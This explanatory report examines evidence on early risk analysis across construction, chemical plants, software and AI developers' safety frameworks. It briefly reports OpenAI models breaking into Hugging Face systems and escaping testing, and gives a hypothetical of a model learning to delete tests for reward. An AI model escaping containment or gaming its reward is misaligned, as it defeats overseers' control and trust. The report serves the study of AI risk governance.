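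But accident rates were already falling in some countries before they adopted the rules. Austria's rate fell by 43% in the four years before adoption and by 26% in the six years after, but Belgium's fell by 9% in the four years before and by 42% in the six years after.

Ireland's accident rate nearly doubled, but a construction boom was bringing in many inexperienced workers, and the authorities also changed how they collected accident data. Martínez Aires and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of the directive's own effect.

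A stricter test is whether injuries fell below the level predicted by the earlier trend. In *Interventions to prevent injuries in construction workers*, van der Molen, Lehtola and colleagues (2012) applied this test to the data from Austria, Belgium and Germany, to Britain's 1995 rules on design and management, and to three studies of US safety rules. None showed a significant reduction, and the combined results showed a slight rise in injuries compared with the trend.

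That increase disappeared when new studies were added. Van der Molen, Basnet and colleagues' *Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers* (2018) covers nine studies of regulation. The combined estimate was a small initial fall of 0.33 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.08 to a rise of 1.41. The review rates this evidence as very low quality, and it cannot rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

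These studies test laws, which can fail because people don't follow them. Van der Molen and colleagues had no data on compliance. Behm's dissertation cites British research that found many designers ignored the rules and knew little about health and safety. The 2012 review lists safer building design among the measures that researchers haven't yet evaluated properly.

Researchers also dispute when to look for a rule's effect on injuries. One US study reported a benefit three years after a rule on fall protection took effect. Van der Molen and colleagues rejected this finding because the study's researchers had no reason to expect a three-year delay and had chosen it to fit the data. But some delay is likely with a design rule, because crews may spend years building projects designed before the rule took effect. Researchers could allow for a delay by choosing its length before they look at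 the injury data.

Changes in accident reporting can hide the effect of a safety reform, as Sweden's experience shows. In 2009, Sweden clarified who was responsible for safety during planning and construction. *A Post-Analysis of the Introduction of the EU Directive 92/57/EEC* (2022) reports that by 2016, accident rates had risen in nine of 12 construction trades. During the same period, Sweden introduced online reporting and began to compensate injured workers from the first day of absence, which made minor injuries easier and more worthwhile to report. In demolition, accidents causing more than two weeks' absence fell from 10.8 to 4.8 per 1,000 workers.

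Process hazard analysis in chemical plants is a closer parallel to threat modelling. A team works through the plant's equipment and procedures to find what could go wrong, such as a valve sticking or a pump losing power. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made this analysis compulsory for plants with highly hazardous chemicals in 1992, as part of a wider safety standard.

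In *A twenty-year review of the effectiveness of OSHA's Process Safety Management Standard*, Hoyle (2012) still considered the standard's effect an open question. Hoyle was a senior investigator at the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents. A simple before-and-after comparison could not easily separate the effect of the analysis from that of the rest of the standard, which also covers maintenance, operating procedures and changes to equipment.

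The dispute continues over a related programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In February 2026, the agency proposed removing some of the programme's requirements. According to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, the EPA was targeting burdensome requirements that lack specific data showing they reduce accidental releases. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

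The EPA also argues that a decline in accidents from 2014 to 2023 shows existing prevention programmes are sufficient. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that this period came before the main provisions of the 2024 rule took effect and still included 335 accidents with effects beyond the plant. The decline therefore cannot show whether the newer requirements work. The older ones may not have caused it either, since plants may have changed their equipment, output or reporting over the decade.

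### Building a plant and running one

Construction injuries usually affect the people doing the work, and the danger ends when they finish. An accident at an operating plant can happen decades after construction and harm people who had no part in it. *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), in which state attorneys general oppose the EPA's proposal, describes a hydrogen sulfide release at a PEMEX refinery in Texas in October 2024. It killed two workers and injured 35 more, and the authorities told people in the surrounding city to stay indoors for three hours.

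A good construction safety record is weak evidence about the risk of hazardous chemical releases. IPA found that refining projects had fewer construction injuries than pharmaceutical ones. Yet OSHA reports that, since 1992, refining has had more fatal or catastrophic incidents involving releases of highly hazardous chemicals than any other industry. In one of the worst refinery accidents, a vapour cloud exploded at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, killing 15 people and seriously injuring 180, according to ISHN's *OSHA Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*. Refineries handle large amounts of dangerous material, so the contrast doesn't mean that their owners plan badly.

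Most AI incidents, including some before release, resemble accidents at an operating plant, because the harm comes from what the system does and can reach outsiders. For example, when OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, the incident was more like a chemical leak during tests of a new plant than a worker falling off the plant's roof.

In AI training, the closest match to a construction injury is a mistake in the training process, such as a hurried change to the rewards that spoils a week of reinforcement learning. IPA's findings give some reason to expect fewer such mistakes when the plan is settled early. For harm caused by the model, process hazard analysis is the better comparison, and its effect on accident rates is still disputed.

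## Are software faults cheaper to fix when they are found early?

Software faults are usually cheaper to fix when they are found early, but the saving varies widely. Companies reported that a late repair to a large system in the 1970s could cost 100 times as much as an early one. In 171 smaller projects from 2006 to 2014, repairs took only slightly longer at the end of development than at the start. It is less clear whether analysing a design for security flaws leads to fewer flaws in the finished product.

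Software is a useful check on the pattern in capital projects because a program already in use is easier to change than a refinery's foundations. If early planning helps mainly because physical structures are hard to change, it should help less in software.

### The cost-to-fix curve

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, published the best-known version of the curve in his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. For large projects, the cost of correcting a fault rises about a hundredfold before the customer even receives the software. The data came from large systems at IBM, the aerospace company TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs, according to Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*

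The usual explanation is that the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work comes to depend on it. Suppose the requirements for a booking system wrongly say that all customers pay in dollars. Correcting that sentence on the first day takes a minute. A year later, programmers may have written hundreds of lines of code that assume dollars, along with matching tests and manuals, and all of these would need correcting too.

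The numbers behind the curve are hard to check. The companies' individual data points are not public, and the original sources measured cost in different units, including working hours, calendar time and money. Later writers often repeated the claim without adding evidence. Menzies and colleagues examined a 2004 report on NASA projects that listed nine earlier estimates of the rising cost. Four were fictitious examples, and only Boehm's was based on project data. Another popular set of ratios is attributed to the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. *Rubric*, an online investigation of the ratios' origins, concludes that the institute was a corporate training programme and that any original data date from 1981 or earlier.

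Some other companies reported steep increases. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM said at workshops that fixing faults in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, after delivery as it did early on, but they did not provide the underlying figures. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, by contrast, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

Boehm later qualified the claim. Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) says that repairs after delivery are "often" 100 times more expensive than early ones, but only about five times more expensive for small, non-critical systems. It also estimates that projects spend 40 to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, meaning repairs that developers could have made more cheaply earlier or prevented. Some rework is unavoidable, because users often discover what they need only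 by trying a prototype.

Cost per fault can also be misleading. Suppose a round of testing takes 100 hours however many faults it finds. If it finds 50, that is two hours per fault. If a careful team has left only five to find, it is 20 hours per fault, so late faults look ten times as expensive even though the software is better.

### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues looked for the curve in records from 171 commercial projects. A typical project had about six people and lasted two months. The products included banking systems, medical devices and engineering tools. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Developers using it log their working time in minutes and record the stages at which each fault arose and was removed.

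The researchers measured delay as the gap between those two stages. To estimate the cost of a repair, they divided the time spent on a review or test, including any repairs, by the number of faults it found. The median times in minutes were:

| Origin of the fault | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
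| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Unit tests check individual pieces of code, integration tests check whether the pieces work together, and system tests check the whole program. The only statistically significant increase in repair time was for faults from the planning stage, which took a median of eight minutes to fix when found in a requirements review and 24 when found in unit testing. The researchers also looked at the slowest repairs, since a median can stay low even if a few repairs take very long. At the 90th percentile, the largest increase was threefold.

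These results rule out a hundredfold rise in repair time in projects of this kind, but a smaller rise is still likely. For all three types of fault in the table, the median repair time was at least 40% higher in integration testing than in the first review. Repair times varied so widely that even the 2.5-fold rise for requirements faults was not statistically significant.

The records stop before delivery, so they exclude the cost of repairing software that customers already use. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older curves climbed steeply before delivery too, which makes the comparison fair for that period. They had no data on how serious each fault was, and they don't claim that the result applies to teams using other methods. The paper discloses that two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes the Team Software Process.

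The projects were also short. In a two-month project, a fault found late is only a few weeks old, and whoever made it probably still remembers the code. More importantly, these teams reviewed their work at every stage and removed 44% of the faults before coding began. A flat curve for these teams doesn't show that other teams could skip the early reviews without harm.

### Why some late repairs are cheap

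Technology has probably narrowed the difference in cost between fixing faults early and fixing them late. Boehm first reported this difference in 1976, when programmers still used punched cards. Menzies and colleagues mention that Facebook could send a new 1.5-gigabyte version of its software to its servers in 30 minutes, and did so every day.

Modular design helps too, by confining most repairs to one small part of the program. In a million-line missile defence system, the cost of repairs rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to the team's early planning of the architecture, meaning how the system is divided into parts and how those parts connect.

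How much harder a mistake becomes to fix over time also depends on the kind of mistake. A programmer who types a plus sign instead of a minus can usually correct it in one place, even years later, but the booking system that assumes dollars has the same mistake in its prices, refunds and tax reports. The table above fits this explanation. Between the first review and system testing, the median repair time rises by 30% for coding faults and 85% for requirements faults, although neither increase is statistically significant.

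Large systems have more parts that can depend on a bad decision. *The ROI of systems engineering* (Boehm, Valerdi and Honour, 2008) analysed 161 software projects and adjusted for other influences on cost. Small projects that did minimal work on architecture and risks cost 18% more than small projects that did very thorough work, and for very large projects the difference was 92%.

The value of early risk analysis depends on how sharply repair costs rise with delay, because a hazard may never materialise. Suppose an early measure would prevent the whole loss, which is just the cost of a later repair, and that repair costs three times as much as the measure. Ignoring the cost of the analysis, the measure is worthwhile only if the hazard has more than a one in three chance of materialising. If the late repair costs 100 times as much, a chance above 1% is enough.

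### Looking for security flaws in a design

In software security, a threat model describes how an attacker could damage a system. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains how Microsoft builds one. For each component of the design, the team lists the assets that the software must protect and the interfaces through which someone could reach them. It then works out what could harm each asset, how likely that is, and what would reduce the risk. Programmers and testers can also use the results to see which code needs the most care.

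Teams typically start with a diagram of how data moves through the system and check it against a list of threats. A common list is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. On a bank's password-reset page, an attacker could pose as a customer (spoofing) or learn which email addresses have accounts (information disclosure). The team could prevent the disclosure by showing the same message for every address, which is a trivial change at the design stage.

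*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two threat-modelling tools on two programs deliberately built with security holes. The researchers gave the tools diagrams and descriptions of the programs, then compared the results with the 70 known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model, covered 65 (93%) in its best configuration and 53 (76%) when it had only the diagram for the larger program.

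Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in an AI customer-support feature, although it did well on some conventional flaws. A tool with an out-of-date list of threats could therefore give false reassurance about a new kind of system. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners gave the highest ratings to a method whose catalogue included threats specific to generative AI, which suggests that they value up-to-date lists.

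The coverage figures bear on whether analysts find the hazard, the first link in the break-even formula, but they are probably too high. Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, and an expert decided whether each predicted threat matched a known vulnerability. A tool could therefore score well by producing hundreds of vague warnings that don't help a team decide what to fix first. The test programs also contain mostly well-known types of flaw.

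Controlled experiments have mainly compared ways of doing threat analysis. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) measured the productivity and precision of two versions of STRIDE. An earlier experiment, described in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), measured both in an academic setting, along with the share of threats that participants found. Such experiments can help a company choose a method, but they don't show whether the resulting software has fewer vulnerabilities.

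The best-known evidence on vulnerabilities comes from Microsoft, which made threat modelling part of a wider process called the Security Development Lifecycle. The process also includes training, automated code checks, security testing and an independent review before release. Microsoft reported that Windows Server 2003, the first operating system developed with large parts of this process, had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000.

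That is a large fall, but the two systems differed in other ways, and the number of vulnerabilities reported in a year also depends on how many people look for them. The fall is also weak evidence for early analysis in particular, because much of the improvement may have come from late testing. Windows Server 2003 was already in its verification phase in early 2002, when Microsoft introduced a concentrated round of code reviews and security tests. Lipner and Howard call this timing a historical accident, though Microsoft later decided that a late round was good practice.

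Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) reports that an outside researcher, David Litchfield, also credited the process for the low number of flaws in Microsoft's SQL Server database since 2002. He said Microsoft benefited from feeding the lessons of past flaws back into its process, and he criticised its competitor Oracle for repeating basic mistakes. If he is right, early analysis works better for a company that has already made and studied similar mistakes, which puts anyone building a new kind of system at a disadvantage.

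Threat modelling may also help protect systems already in use. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 people at the organisation that defends New York City's computers (*The Battle for New York*). Over the next 120 days, the participants' new defences blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three vulnerabilities in public web servers. The study had no comparison group, so some of this might have happened without the training.

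Together, these studies make it plausible that a secure development process reduces vulnerabilities, but they don't separate the effect of threat modelling before coding from that of other practices. Practices later in development may matter as much. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) studied packages in npm, a large collection of shared JavaScript code, and found strong associations between security outcomes and practices such as code review and regular maintenance.

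### Engineering effort and project performance

Systems engineering is the work of turning a customer's needs into requirements, dividing a system into parts, and checking that the parts work together. *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (Elm and Goldenson, 2012) surveyed 148 projects to see whether those that did more systems engineering performed better. Most were US defence projects, and the median contract was worth about $50m.

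In the questionnaire, respondents reported which of 51 work products, such as a list of requirements or a test plan, each project had and how good they were. They also reported on cost, schedule and technical performance. The researchers divided the projects into three groups of similar size on each measure. The top group for performance included 15% of the projects with the least systems engineering and 57% of those with the most.

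They summarised the relationship with a statistic called gamma, which compares every pair of projects that fall into different groups on both measures. A gamma of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the project with more systems engineering always performed better. Gamma was 0.49 overall, so the project with more systems engineering performed better in about 75% of these pairs. It was 0.62 among the more challenging projects and 0.34 among the easier ones, which is consistent with the finding that early work saves more on very large software projects.

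Risk management, the practice closest to front-loaded risk analysis, had one of the weakest relationships with performance (a gamma of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for project planning). Elm and Goldenson suggest that most projects already managed risks fairly well, leaving little variation to study. Troubled projects may also write longer lists of risks, which would hide some of the benefit. The questions mostly concerned lists, plans and status records, which a project can have while still ignoring the risks they describe.

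The survey has some of the same weaknesses as the studies of capital projects. For example, participation was voluntary, the ratings came from people who knew how the project was going, and the ability of the teams may have confounded the results. The pattern may also not hold in other industries. *The Business Case for Systems Engineering* (Goldenson and Elm, 2014) found significant differences in effectiveness between defence and non-defence projects.

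*Systems engineering return on investment* estimates that the best level of systems engineering for a median programme is 14.4% of its total cost, so more effort is not always better. It estimates a return as high as seven to one for programmes that do little systems engineering, and roughly half that for median ones.

### Patchable and fixed parts of an AI system

Even in software, some decisions are hard to reverse. Menzies and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier, where a mistake in the basic design may be too expensive to correct, while the programs for the lifts and radar displays can be changed more freely. By analogy, an AI model's weights would be harder to change than the software around them, but the projects described above don't provide repair costs for either.

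Filters, written instructions and access rules can be patched much like ordinary software. A developer can edit the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, test the new wording overnight, and restore the old version if the new one causes problems. Restricting a tool to vetted security firms may require only a change of settings. A filter may be a trained model, but developers can replace it without changing the main model. However, a new instruction can also affect answers on unrelated subjects, so each change needs broad testing.

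A programmer can often trace a fault to a few lines of code and replace them, but developers have no such simple way to remove unwanted knowledge from a model's weights. Further training can change learned behaviour, although experiments are needed to show how well the change lasts.

Some faults are easy to correct before training but become hard to remove once training is under way. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, but the scoring code also gives a reward if the model deletes the tests. An engineer can correct the scoring code in minutes before the training run. After weeks of training, the same correction will stop the reward for deleting tests, but the model may already have learned to do it. A small error in the scoring code, like one in a software requirement, can affect everything built afterwards.

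Early analysis is therefore most likely to save rework when it covers training data and rewards, and it has to be finished before the run that uses them. Developers can often add filters and access rules later, but these need to be ready before the model can do harm. If the model can use computers during training or testing, they need to be ready before that stage starts.

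## What can an AI developer settle before a training run, and what do developers do now?

Before a training run, a developer can work out how the planned model might cause harm, how much risk to accept, which test results would signal danger, and how strong the safeguards would then need to be. The developer can test the model and search it for unforeseen dangers only once it exists. The leading AI companies do some of the early work, but most of their written rules apply to a model that already exists, and many apply only before its release.

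### A plan made without the model

Campos and colleagues wrote their proposal at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They propose that developers do most of the risk analysis while still allocating computing power and running preliminary experiments. Starting then leaves more time for safeguards that are slow to build, such as protecting the weights from theft. A team that starts well before launch is also under less commercial pressure to compromise on safety.

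The developer begins with threat models. It goes through the known risks in published research and leaves one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the planned model. Campos and colleagues recommend two techniques from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts with an event and branches into its possible consequences. For malicious software, it might start with a criminal group getting access to the model, and one branch would end with the model refusing to help. A fault tree works backwards from the harm. In the same example, it would start with a company's locked files and list everything that must have failed, such as the developer's filter and the company's own defences.

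The developer then sets a risk tolerance, which is the highest level of risk it will accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as probability times severity per year. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, and that companies should set and document their own until regulators do. A company without a stated tolerance still accepts some risk, but outsiders can't tell how much.

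In the invented example from earlier, 100 criminal groups cause an expected $10m of damage a year without the model and $24m with it. Suppose the developer will accept at most $5m of that extra $14m.

Next, it needs a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable sign of danger. This is usually a test score, here the share of malicious-software tasks that the model completes. Specialists might judge that a model scoring 60% would cause the extra $14m of damage, so 60% becomes the threshold. The developer also needs a key control indicator (KCI), which measures how well the safeguards work. In this case, it could be the share of criminal groups that still get useful help from the model. If all the groups are alike, the limit is:

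largest acceptable share = $5m ÷ $14m ≈ 36%

A model that reaches 60% on the tasks would therefore need safeguards that stop at least 64 of the 100 groups. In reality, the groups that do the most damage may also be the best at getting around filters, so a careful developer would set a stricter limit.

Setting any two of the tolerance, the danger and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. With a tolerance of $2m, only 14 groups could get help. If the best available safeguards stopped half of the groups, the developer would have to limit the model's ability so that, without safeguards, it added no more than $10m of damage. Campos and colleagues consider this the usual situation for the most serious risks, where few safeguards exist and a developer can mainly change how capable the model is.

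Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to real damage remains difficult. Their method shows which estimate the decision depends on, but a wrong estimate can change the result a lot. If the extra damage were $50m rather than $14m, the acceptable share would fall from 36% to 10%.

Campos and colleagues divide the safeguards into three types. Containment measures prevent the model's theft or escape. They matter here because a criminal with a stolen copy of the weights can avoid the developer's filters. Deployment measures, such as filters and identity checks, limit what users can do. Assurance processes provide evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no assurance process that could give strong guarantees for language models.

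The last part of the plan is to predict which safeguards the model will need. Developers can use scaling laws, which are trends relating a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Suppose smaller models' scores on the malicious-software tasks rise steadily with computing power, and the trend predicts a score of 70% for the planned model. That is above the 60% threshold, so before training begins, the developer can start building the filter and the system for vetting customers, and can leave attack code out of the training data. The forecast may be wrong, so Campos and colleagues want developers to keep checking it against actual scores during training.

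### What has to wait for the model

The two main tasks that Campos and colleagues leave for later are measuring the risk indicators on the real model and open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm without limiting themselves to a list of known risks. For example, testers might discover the effect of a long context, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once. A threat model for biological weapons might cover only what a model learned in training and omit the documents a user could give it. The same omission would weaken the plan for malicious software, because a criminal could paste in the attack manuals that the developer had left out of the training data.

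Developers also have to keep measuring how well their safeguards work. They can test a filter on an older model, but the new one might phrase a harmful answer in a way that the filter doesn't recognise. Testing only at the end would be too late for some dangers, because a model that can use computers could cause harm during training. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the tests at set time intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion.

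Someone also has to act on the results. The proposal makes a named manager responsible for each risk and has a separate senior executive challenge that manager's decisions. Independent auditors and the board check both. This arrangement is meant to make it more likely that a warning leads to action, the second link in the break-even formula. It comes from established practice in other industries, but Campos and colleagues offer no data showing that AI developers who follow it have fewer incidents.

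### Company rules by stage

AI companies describe their approaches in published safety frameworks. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. All of these tests require at least a partly trained model.

The table covers four leading companies. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy described here.

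| Company | Before a training run | During training or development | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues (a guideline) | Safeguards if a model reaches the Critical threshold; monitoring of reinforcement learning on the most capable models | Safeguards if a model reaches the High threshold; tests against performance levels set in advance |
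| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | None described | Tests at set intervals of time and computing power; a pause in training more capable models if safeguards fall short | Safeguards that depend on the model's capability level |
| Google DeepMind | None described | Stronger security recommended as capabilities rise | Safeguards that it "may include" if a model reaches a critical level |
| Meta | Estimate of the model's capabilities based on comparable models; threat modelling | Checks against that estimate, which can trigger further tests | Assessment of the remaining risk; approval by a senior manager |

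Meta's process is the closest to the planning that Campos and colleagues propose. According to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta outlines each model's expected abilities, computing needs and planned release, then evaluates comparable models. If those models can already write working ransomware, Meta has good reason to expect that its own will too. Meta also holds workshops with experts to look for new threats and designs tests for any they find. The process ends with a decision on deployment, though, and Meta doesn't describe a similar approval for starting a training run.

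Meta has also tightened the wording of its rule. Its earlier framework covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, according to Stelling and colleagues. The new one covers models that would "substantially contribute" to one. Under the old wording, a company could argue that its model added no risk because criminals could use a competitor's instead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for models with Critical capability. A model that reaches High but not Critical capability could therefore finish training before its safeguards against misuse are ready. That timing is reasonable for a filter on users' requests, but too late for changes to the pretraining data.

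OpenAI's original framework put more emphasis on looking ahead, with a promise to forecast how risks would develop so that there would be time to prepare safeguards. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. This approach doesn't need an accurate forecast, but the developer has to prepare safeguards even for a model that turns out to be harmless. By the break-even formula, it is worthwhile if the expected loss that the safeguards prevent, p·m·L, is larger than their cost, E.

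Planning before a run is also harder when there is no obvious run to plan for. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning sometimes let the company improve a model without a major new training run. OpenAI responded by building automated tests that it can repeat more often. A developer could use the same threat model for several such updates if someone checks whether each update creates a new danger.

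In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company had also made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safeguards that start with isolating models during research, followed by testing alignment and monitoring behaviour in internal use, and then preventing misuse after release.

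### An outside assessment of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. They weighted the criteria by importance and gave lower marks for vague wording such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%). Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

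The companies scored lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, with a median of 17%, and the best commitments combined would have scored only 39%. This category covers risk tolerances and the thresholds for danger and safeguards. Campos and colleagues think a developer can do most of this work before training, so the lack of a finished model probably doesn't explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development.

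No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say how likely such an event would have to be for the company to stop. None of the companies set a proper numerical target for its deployment safeguards, such as a limit on how often users may get around a model's refusals. Under this approach, the specialists in the malicious-software example could set the 60% danger threshold, but nobody would have decided how many of the 100 groups the safeguards must stop.

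Companies scored close to zero for finding unknown risks, with none above 10%. OpenAI's first framework had promised a continuous search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, but by the time of the assessment that promise had either disappeared or become too vague to earn much credit. Open-ended red-teaming requires a model, but a company can decide before training who will do it, how long they will have, and who will read their findings.

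Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored at least 50% for a commitment to stop development if safeguards prove inadequate. Even these commitments had gaps. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system in some circumstances. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when judging whether safeguards were adequate. If one company weakens its safeguards, others can use that as a reason to weaken theirs.

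The scores partly reflect the assessors' own views. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI and took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, so a low score means a company departs from SaferAI's proposal, not necessarily that its models are dangerous. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, used broader evidence about the companies' safety work and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. But SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check its judgements.

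### Safety cases for training

A company with a risk tolerance and good tests may still need to explain why it thinks a particular run is safe. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which they describe as addressing whether a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to development, which includes designing and training a model.

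A safety case for an AI model typically relies on one or more of three arguments, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the malicious-software example, the developer might argue that the model can't write such software, that filters and access controls would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model would be unlikely to attempt it. Before training, the claim that the model lacks the ability is only a forecast, and evidence about its behaviour has to come from earlier models. The argument about controls is the easiest to support early because the developer can attack its filters and isolated test environments with an existing model, though a more capable model might still get through them.

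In its September 2026 guidelines on safety documentation for reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

The Chinese journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation covers the training meant to make the model behave as intended, the isolation of the model, and the monitoring of the run. For example, under the guidelines, developers should look for flaws in the training tasks that let the model earn rewards by cheating, and keep tamper-proof records of what the model did so that investigators can trace the cause of an incident.

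Someone other than the document's writer then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to answer it. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

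These rules address a weakness of many stage gates, which let a project go ahead despite a reviewer's objections. A veto gives a warning more force than advice does, and the written dissent makes the warning harder to ignore. But the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and the research leaders among them may want the run to continue. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so it is too early to tell whether they reduce incidents.

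The guidelines also apply to reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, so they come too late to affect what the base model learned. OpenAI's earlier hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run was a similar gate.

### What the law adds

European and Californian law both use the companies' frameworks. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, these providers can show that they comply by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally.

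OpenAI (2026) released a framework for both sets of rules in May. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets them at each stage:

| Stage | OpenAI's approach |
|---|---|
| Before training | Threat models and risk scenarios, with no deadline tied to the start of a run |
| During development | Risk assessment that "may take place" |
| Before deployment | Tests against performance levels set in advance; no deployment if the remaining risk is too high |
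| After deployment | Monitoring, investigation of incidents, and reports to the authorities where required |

The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. This suggests that OpenAI thinks it must meet these duties mainly at deployment, though one company's interpretation doesn't determine what the law requires.

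Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a company up to $1m each time it violates its own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. That is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. Tying fines to a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less, for example by not committing to finish a threat model before training.

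The rules also focus on very large harms. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1bn in losses. In the invented example, criminals using the model carry out 24 successful attacks a year at $1m each, so no single attack is near that threshold. A developer that did only the analysis needed for such disasters could miss smaller harms that add up.

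Outsiders also tend to get information late. Campos and colleagues want developers to share their threat models with stakeholders, who could point out a missing threat while there is still time to change the training data. Meta publishes its report on a model's risks around the time of release, after it has made the main training decisions. It also plans to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use "as appropriate", which leaves the timing largely to Meta.

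### Promises and practice

A company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI had also included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but left them out of the final version, which it published a month after Grok 4. Grok 4's scores on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

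Recent reports describe OpenAI failing both to foresee a danger and to act on a warning. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing. Executives told them the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

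Outsiders could not have learned of either failure in advance from a published framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that, without independent audits, nobody outside a company can tell undocumented good work from unkept promises. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could at least check whether a team had finished its threat model before training began.

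## How much of a new model's risk can be foreseen?

Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a planned model will predict ordinary text, but they are much worse at forecasting which dangerous abilities it will have. Weak forecasts lower the chance that analysts find a hazard and someone acts on it, which is d in the break-even formula.

Most of the capital projects described earlier were familiar kinds of plant or building. A new AI model is more like a plant whose process nobody has yet run at full scale, and a 1981 study looked at plants of that kind.

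### First-of-a-kind plants

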